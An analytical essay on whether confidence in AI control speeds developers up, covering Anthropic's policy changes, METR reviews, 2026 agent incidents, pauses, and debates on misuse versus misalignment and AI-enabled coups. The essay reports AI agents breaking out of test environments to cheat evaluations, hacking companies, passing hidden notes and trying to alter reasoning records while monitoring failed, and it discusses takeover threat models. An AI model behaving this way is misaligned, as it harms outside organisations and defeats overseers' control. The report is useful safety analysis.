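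The change divided people who follow the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust, because one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place and prefers ambitious goals. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

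Anthropic loosened its release rule because it expected rivals to keep developing AI, not because it had come to think its models were safer. A researcher who looked only at the pace of releases could easily mistake this response to competition for greater confidence in control.

### Held back in April, released in June

In the clearest case of confidence leading to a release, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but released Fable 5, a later model of the same class, in June.

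Whether this is evidence of risk compensation depends on what Anthropic would have done without the new safeguards. If it would have released the model in April anyway, the safeguards and the policy behind them delayed the release by two months. If it would have kept such models restricted for a year, the safeguards brought the public release forward by ten months. Anthropic's statements in April suggest the second scenario is more likely, but competition might have led it to release the model well before a year was up.

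The confidence was also limited to one kind of danger, since Anthropic's new safeguards were mainly filters against misuse by customers. Such filters can stop a customer from planning a cyberattack, but they are not designed to change what the model does on its own initiative. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with the cyber filters switched off. The model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

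### Low risk for the wrong reason

In their early years, the release policies also focused mainly on misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to assess the danger that models might act against their developer. It concluded that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate to "low".

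Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate with three linked claims: its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm. One argument for the second claim is that earlier Anthropic models have shown no sign of such misalignment. The report's stated limitations include that capabilities and inclinations could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

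METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

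The reason for a low risk matters because some reasons last longer than others. In a made-up example, a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, inclined to do so, and not stopped by safeguards, and the three chances are independent:

| | Able | Inclined | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once models are able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Company B | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

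Both companies would almost certainly have avoided a catastrophe so far, and both could honestly report the same low risk. But if that record makes both confident enough to build a stronger model, company A's risk rises a hundredfold. No one can tell from the lack of a catastrophe which company a developer resembles, because either a weak model or good control could explain it. METR judges Anthropic to be closer to company A.

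It is also getting harder to verify that a model's capabilities are limited. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of information from Anthropic. If the safety of the next model again depends on what it can't do, the evidence of those limits is likely to be weaker than it was in June.

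The threshold for AI that automates AI research has a similar problem. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic will count the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. It won't count it as crossed if overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if the pace would have halved as easy ideas ran out, but AI systems doing research kept it constant, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and Anthropic still wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

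METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and drew on much more access, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July.

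### Do rules that demand proof slow developers down?

Supporters of release policies can argue that the policies make developers more cautious, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. A company with no policy releases a model unless somebody finds a good reason not to, whereas a policy requires staff to show that the model is safe enough and makes every gap in the evidence a reason to wait. A developer that cannot justify confidence in its model therefore moves more slowly than it would have without a policy.

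There is some evidence for this. Anthropic believes the fixed requirements in its policy succeeded in forcing difficult safety work to happen on time. The first version required full assessments every three months, which took so much of its teams' time that the company extended the interval to six. A company with no interest in safeguards would also probably not have accepted the two-month delay between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

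A demand for proof should slow a company most when proof becomes hard to provide. That was happening by February 2026. Anthropic admitted that its judgement about automated research had become more subjective than it would like, and a strict reading of the old rule would have meant waiting for better evidence. Instead, Anthropic replaced the rule that month, citing competition. It also replaced detailed lists of future safeguards with a general demand for strong arguments. This general demand may produce better arguments than a checklist would, but failure to meet it is harder to identify.

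There is also no agreed standard of proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies don't make structured safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests because it has become safer or because training has taught it to do well on such tests.

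Outside reviewers can't enforce a standard either. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. METR published its view that the February report fell short, but it had no power to hold back a model. A rule of this kind can slow a developer down by weeks or months as long as the developer wants to keep it. If the delay would make the company fall behind its competitors, the rule can slow it down only if someone else can enforce it.

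## AI developers when confidence fell: the calls to slow down in 2026

If confidence in control makes developers go faster, losing it should make them slow down. In the second half of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, leaders of both companies warned that control was getting harder, and both companies announced that they were slowing down. Whether they did slow down is much harder to document than the announcements.

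### Incidents, pauses and a public call

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they would favour a pause if their rivals joined it. Such an offer does not require a company to slow down while its rivals keep going. Amodei also published a 20,000-word essay on AI's risks that month. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, rated the essay's remedies more highly than its warnings.

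The incidents began to come to light in July. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The chronology in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, traces the attack to OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment to cheat on one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The models had passed notes to one another for months and had also broken into a second company. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests.

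OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test, and Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against the safeguards on public chatbots, but better evidence that the companies misjudged when they could do without them. Switching on the safeguards inside the company could be part of the remedy, and would be a much smaller burden than slowing down. But OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag the agents' behaviour, and Sam Manning of GovAI said the agents had tried to alter the records of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

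In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* that the pause was partial. Harrison Dupré (2026) added in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was slowing releases as well as development.

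In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution" and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Around the same time, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the BBC that everyone could soon die if development didn't slow down.

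Amodei's own call followed on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slower capability gains. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal fanatically. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

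Only the second reason is a loss of confidence in existing control methods. The first is a rise in capabilities, which could make a developer more cautious even if its methods still worked as well as before. Amodei also argued that extra time had become more useful. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

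The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but their presence doesn't slow development.

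Elon Musk called Amodei "right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also responded favourably. President Trump objected that slowing down would let China catch up, and China's foreign ministry described the calls as "fearmongering", according to a TechRadar article with the same title as the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, which was unlikely to persuade the Chinese government to support his call.

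On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. At the Department of Education, the agents had found keys that give access to government data, though they gathered only public information. Within hours, the company paused training of its latest models, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

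This statement directly links pace to confidence. The two pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that lost confidence slows development, because they closely followed the incidents and stopped training rather than just delaying a product. But they seem to have been short. Condon dates the first pause to July, and OpenAI must have resumed at least some of the training before late September, when it stopped again.

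### Limits that move with confidence

By November, some employees had lost more confidence than their companies admitted. Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

OpenAI's leaders proposed limits. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested measuring capabilities by how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The measure, called log-perplexity or pre-training loss, averages the following quantity over all the tokens in a test text:

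loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a pause again"; 苏, 2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest GPT-6 models. Pachocki expected new and unpredictable abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

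On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, widened this into a general principle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that alignment wouldn't be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows.

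These limits would restrict how far developers go but not how fast. Like the companies' release policies, they would also let developers proceed when they are confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. Pachocki's version is safer in this respect, because optimism alone can't produce a missing monitoring technique. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the OpenAI essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

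Loss per token is a flawed measure because it depends on how a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 175, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.69. With a limit of 0.70, the second model's developer would have to stop while the first could continue. Measuring loss per word would solve this particular problem.

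Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Because loss describes a model before that stage of training, a company at the limit could put its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep raising capabilities without breaking the rule. By then the two companies had exchanged figures and objections, but they hadn't agreed on a limit or on what would allow them to cross it.

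### Did development slow down?

Anthropic announced its own measures on the same day as the Altman and Brockman essay. It had delayed the pre-training of its next model, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. The company also introduced a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones. Together with OpenAI's pauses, these are the main steps that slowed development itself:

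| Step | What the company held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Some frontier training | Over, at least in part, by late September |
| OpenAI's second pause | Training of its latest models | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

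Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Postponing internal use slows the research that would have used the model. Development could still speed up during a pause in releases, because a model that customers can't use may still help the company build its successor.

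Releases did not become noticeably less frequent. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra by early September, weeks after the news of its first pause. By December it was offering version 6.2. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, version 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. But a model released in September gets most of its abilities from earlier training, so these dates can't show whether development had slowed. Any large effect of the autumn's pauses would appear in the releases of 2027.

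Measurements indicate that research inside the companies sped up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated, from ratings by Anthropic's own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. Outsiders can't check that finding very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Pachocki said that OpenAI's pre-training loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though mostly because of long-running research and more computing power.

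The delays look small compared with a speed-up of that size. If a company's research runs at twice its old speed but stops completely for six weeks, it still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. And delaying one training run doesn't stop all research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but that is a poor measure of how much time society gains.

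The waiting period probably matters even less for now. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster. A company that goes without it for 14 days loses 1.4 days of work at the old speed. Amodei has recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and a 90-day wait would lose nine days of work. The wait would have a larger effect if each new model greatly accelerated the next, which Amodei wants to prevent. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

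Financial commitments also point towards more development. In its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments make a long pause in development expensive, but they don't prove that the company will train models faster, because it can also use the capacity for safety research or for customers.

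No binding agreement limited anyone's pace. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but neither leader promised to slow down.

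### Other reasons to slow down

The timing of OpenAI's pauses also fits explanations other than lost confidence. Condon notes that AI companies were under pressure from lawmakers, and the second pause came just after OpenAI admitted that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. A company in that position has a reason to pause training even if it trusts its models completely. Public opinion is another possible reason, since the CBS News poll that month found that Americans wanted slower AI development.

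No comparable company was free of incidents, so nobody can say how much each of these pressures contributed. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is suggestive at best. OpenAI had the more serious incident in July and stopped training within weeks, while Anthropic did not put off a training run until November. Lost confidence would explain that order, but so would stronger outside pressure on OpenAI. Amodei said Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident, although in September he had urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported from an AI conference in October and gave the fallout from that incident as one of two reasons the debate there had become more urgent.

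Even if lost confidence caused the pauses, extra confidence may not speed companies up to the same degree. A developer may slow down when its agents attack another company but keep its usual pace when a new safeguard works. However, OpenAI's condition for resuming training does show that greater confidence can end a pause.

Critics most often attribute the calls to slow down to commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that stop others from overtaking it. According to 苏, outsiders suspected OpenAI of wanting common limits to buy time, as a company that is behind would. A common limit is unlikely to improve both companies' positions relative to each other, but it could help both against smaller competitors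 or spare them the cost of the next training run.

Some of the companies' actions required sacrifices. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. Anthropic moved staff to security work during its delay and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Such work is hard to explain as publicity alone, though a company about to train a more valuable model would also have commercial reasons to protect it from theft.

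Fear of rivals better explains why the companies slowed down so little. The security expert John Strand told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. Firms in the race models have the same problem when they try to stop together. Reuters, in the report The Straits Times carried, also saw Anthropic's choice of 14 days as a sign of the pressure to keep up.

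The companies also hadn't lost all confidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because, in Amodei's view, it is possible to build AI safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. On this account, the company's remaining confidence is part of why it continues developing AI. In January, the obstacle to a pause had been that rivals might not join.

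### Too little, or a mistake

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to this remaining confidence. Amodei's case depends on the belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz thinks, the extra speed isn't worth it.

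Others think slowing down would be a mistake. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it leads China and should stay ahead, and he considers the fears overblown. His argument depends on how large the lead is and how a slowdown would affect it. Amodei believes America can hold China back in other ways, such as controls on chip exports, and can therefore proceed with some caution. Mowshowitz agrees.

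Delay can also lead to deaths, a concern Amodei takes seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-week delay postponed that benefit by six weeks, about 700,000 more people would die. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 12,000. Someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that six weeks of alignment work would noticeably reduce it, should readily accept the delay, while someone who considers extinction practically impossible should reject it. If a rival continues development in the meantime, the delay causes fewer deaths but also improves safety less.

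## The argument that controllable AI is easier to misuse

A slower pace would give researchers more time to make AI controllable, but it wouldn't settle who controls it. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that controllable AI could be dangerous for that reason.

### A plan needs an AI that follows it

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) weighs this argument against the more familiar fear of misaligned AI. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI much better than people at virtually all intellectual work.

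An AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity may take power from people if it has goals of its own, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If it reliably pursues its operators' goals instead, the operators have that power. They could use it to take control of a country covertly, or to manipulate its people into accepting them as leaders, which they couldn't do with an AI that ignored them. Aligning AI with its operators' goals may therefore prevent it from taking over while enabling them to do so.

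A made-up example shows how much reliability matters. A plan has 20 steps and fails if the AI departs from its instructions at any of them. An AI that follows each instruction 90% of the time completes the plan only 12% of the time. An AI that follows each instruction 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

Guest and colleagues, who call this the bad principal problem, add that alignment makes AI safer for a malicious principal to use. A dictator might hesitate to hand surveillance or the army to a system that could cause a catastrophic accident. Better alignment would remove that reason for restraint, and the restraint was protecting everyone else. This is a form of risk compensation. Guest and colleagues also note that a principal can do serious harm while sincerely trying to act ethically.

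The danger from aligned AGI may last longer than the danger from misaligned AGI. Misalignment could almost disappear as a danger once people knew how to align AGI, but aligned AGI would stay dangerous for as long as it existed, because its operators could change their minds or somebody worse could replace them.

### Why it is a tradeoff and not a dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that reducing the risk of misalignment will often increase the risk of misuse, and vice versa, but by an amount that depends on the system and the society around it. They conclude that the situation is less bleak than if success and failure at alignment both led to catastrophe, which would leave no point in choosing between them.

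The argument from the definition of alignment depends on whose wishes the system follows. If an AGI follows only one company's wishes, its goals include no protection for anyone else, but the argument fails if the AGI gives weight to everyone whose interests matter morally. It could be hard to keep an AGI that way, since someone with enough access could retrain it to serve a smaller group.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power for itself but too unreliable for a long conspiracy. Partial alignment could also combine both dangers. The 90% reliable AI in the example usually fails at a 20-step plan, but it would succeed nine times out of ten at a catastrophic attack that takes one step.

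Finally, a principal's aims can change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if it shares its principal's present goals, and dynamically aligned if it also adopts the principal's new goals when they change. If a general gives an AI the goal of defending the country's constitution and later decides to overthrow the government, a statically aligned AI would go on defending the constitution, while a dynamically aligned one would join the coup. But a statically aligned AI can become misaligned when its principal's goals change for good reasons. It is unclear which kind of alignment current training produces. Teaching a model to follow any instruction seems to favour dynamic alignment, while training it on a fixed set of preferences seems to favour static alignment.

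Misaligned systems may also differ in how dangerous they are. An AI with a goal that has no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, has more reason to gather unlimited power than an AI with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight. Researchers could therefore try to reduce the risk of AI takeover without making systems more obedient.

Whether an alignment technique is worth using then depends on how much it lowers the risk of a takeover by AI and how much it raises the risk of a takeover by people. Suppose a technique lowers the risk from AI from 20% to 8% and raises the risk from people from 2% to 6%. If at most one takeover can happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 14%. If the technique raised the risk from people to 16% instead, the total would rise to 24%. No one has reliable figures for either risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment techniques might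 be worth using even if they always made misuse more likely.

### What each technique adds

Companies that train chatbots on feedback usually want them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to people with bad aims, and harmlessness training counteracts this by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even without training to refuse.

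An early experiment at Anthropic supports both parts of this argument. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, introduced a variant of RLHF in which people write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, and then a model, instead of human judges, decides which of two answers is less harmful. The researchers tested several models on 64 prompts chosen to draw out harmful answers. The model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training, while the models also trained for harmlessness became less harmful. The harm scores came from another model that imitated human ratings, and the researchers warned that they might not be well calibrated. The test also measured harmful text rather than catastrophic harm.

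Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their methods "make it easier to train pernicious systems". They reasoned that each step from written instructions to RLHF to constitutional training had made it easier to build models that behave as their creators intend. The stage in which a model revises its own answers may be especially easy to copy because it needs no reinforcement learning. Someone who wants a model with different values can rewrite the principles, which takes much less effort than finding people to judge thousands of answers. Because fewer people see the model's answers during training, developers may also release systems with unnoticed faults.

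Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity. Researchers first train a separate classifier to recognise how the network represents a concept such as honesty. They can then insert that representation to make the model more honest, or a different one to make it more dishonest, so the same technique can be used to improve a model or corrupt it.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument to censorship and manipulation. They compare the methods by what a malicious actor would need in order to use them:

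- Filtering the training data takes access to the whole training process, a great deal of computing power and considerable expertise. It can keep a fact out of a model altogether.
- Changing a model's behaviour after pre-training costs less and has a lasting effect, though others may be able to undo it.
- Hidden instructions added to each conversation cost almost nothing and work immediately, but they leave the model's knowledge untouched.

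So the cheapest methods also give the shallowest control. Ball and Hackemann worry most about governments and the companies that train the largest models, which can afford all three. The same methods can improve a classifier that detects questions about bombs and one that detects questions about a massacre that a government wants people to forget.

### Users, retrainers and designers

The effect of a technique on misuse also depends on what kind of access people have to the model:

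| Who | What they can do | What better alignment changes for them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Send requests and look for jailbreaks | The model refuses more often, but is more helpful if they get past the refusals |
| People who can retrain the model | Remove refusals and train in their own aims | They start from a capable assistant and have better methods for changing it |
| Designers | Change the training, the principles and the internal representations | They can steer the system more precisely |

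People can retrain a model if its weights are open or if the developer sells retraining as a service. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who largely removed the safety training from open-weight language models for hundreds of dollars, on consumer-grade computers. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains roughly the same power over it as its designers have. Representation engineering requires access to a network's internal activity, so only a closed model's designers, or someone who has stolen its weights, can use it on that model.

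Designers are the clearest example of people who could misuse a controllable AI, because they know how to change its behaviour and don't have to break any safeguards to do it. They may be decent and closely supervised, but a government could force them to change the system. Commercial chatbots often refuse harmful requests even from their designers, but that isn't much protection because the designers can retrain the chatbot and ask again.

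Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter speculative and consider only a few techniques. Their case seems strong for designers and people who can retrain a model. It is weaker for ordinary users of closed models, because the training that makes the model useful to them also teaches it to refuse.

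### Nielsen: the danger is the power itself

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks both sides of the debate about losing control to artificial superintelligence (ASI) have missed the main problem, which is the power such systems provide. That power could put humanity in serious danger whether people or machines use it. Nielsen doesn't deny that AI could escape human control, and rejects the suggestion that the worry is merely about misuse.

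Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system would refuse. But armies, open-source developers and people who want an AI that withholds no truths would define dangerous knowledge differently, and they could reuse the techniques behind safe systems to build less restricted ones. Nielsen cites a study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues in which it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight model far more helpful with pandemic agents. The cultist needs only one system that will help. If there were ten such systems, each with an independent 95% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would help would be about 40%.

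The argument depends on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. In Nielsen's version, there is a technology science could discover that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. We don't yet know of such a "recipe for ruin". A superintelligence might find one centuries before people would, if people would ever find one.

Nielsen sees alignment as a kind of safety that the market already supplies, because customers want AI that behaves well. Alignment work makes superintelligence easier to sell and so brings it closer. The record of RLHF suggests that this effect is real, but its size is very uncertain. Meanwhile, few people are paid to stop dangerous technologies from becoming easy to make. In this argument, unlike in the bad principal problem, the cultist need not control the aligned system. Alignment does harm by helping to bring about a world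 where many people have access to superintelligence.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and use AI to help with defence. Nielsen expects these measures to work well at first but doubts that institutions can keep up with superintelligence. Still, this reply gives alignment a value that Nielsen's argument leaves out, because a society can't rely on AI for defence unless the AI does what it should.

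Nielsen also calls alignment work "ultimately counterproductive" if the power of AI is the basic problem. That doesn't quite follow, because Nielsen accepts that such work reduces some risks. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how much sooner it brings superintelligence and what society would have done with the extra time. Losing five years could do great harm if governments would have used them to build defences against engineered viruses, but little if they would have done nothing until superintelligence arrived.

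### A coup that needs few people

Someone who wants to rule the world rather than destroy it needs AI that stays obedient for a long time. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that such AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other people who could refuse. AI systems that do these people's work would remove that obstacle.

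A plot that needs fewer people is much easier to keep secret. Suppose that a plot fails if anyone involved exposes it, and that each person has an independent 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 1,000 people has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of staying secret. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly insist on military AI that is loyal to the leader personally and not to the law. A few people at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government or the army later adopts. A small group could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computer systems. Whether a system with a secret loyalty is aligned depends on whose wishes count, since it would be badly misaligned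 with the army's wishes but do exactly what the plotters wanted.

Such a coup might also make a takeover by AI more likely. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. The commenter added that if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed them power, this would be evidence that alignment was working. If the comment is right, preventing coups by people also reduces the risk of takeover by AI, so the two risks don't trade off here.

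### Refusing harmful users

The most direct reply to these arguments is that most people who might misuse an AI system aren't its principal. Guest and colleagues expect a system aligned with a well-meaning developer to refuse them. Suppose a company has 100 million users, and one in a million would use its AI for a serious attack. Better alignment makes the system more likely to refuse those 100 people. The system has a bad principal only if the company itself, or someone who gains control of it, has bad aims.

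That reply is strong for the commercial chatbots most people use, but it doesn't apply to a model that its owner has built for harmful purposes, or one that a user can retrain. Comparing the number of malicious developers with the number of malicious users can also mislead, because a malicious developer could do far more harm than a typical malicious user.

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They write that without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily, and that alignment matters more as AI acts with less human supervision. They also discuss the view that jailbreaks help protect freedom, because citizens can use them to get information that a government has told a model to withhold, much as people use VPNs to get around internet censorship. But terrorists can use jailbreaks to get past refusals, so a company that eliminates jailbreaks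 protects the public from terrorists while helping governments keep information from their citizens.

### Measures that could lower both risks

This complicates the case for robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this research promising because it makes existing behaviour more reliable without giving anyone a new way to redirect the model. Robustness protects a well-designed system from bad users, but if the designer chose bad goals, it preserves those just as well, and a perfectly robust system could be hard to correct.

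Monitoring and containment may involve less of a tradeoff, because they limit what a system can do without making its goals match anyone's wishes more closely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that such methods could also draw on information about who is using which system and how. But the owner usually runs the monitoring, so it will catch a customer planning an attack more easily than an owner planning a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also propose "worst-case AI safety", research into ways to prevent AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a system's behaviour.

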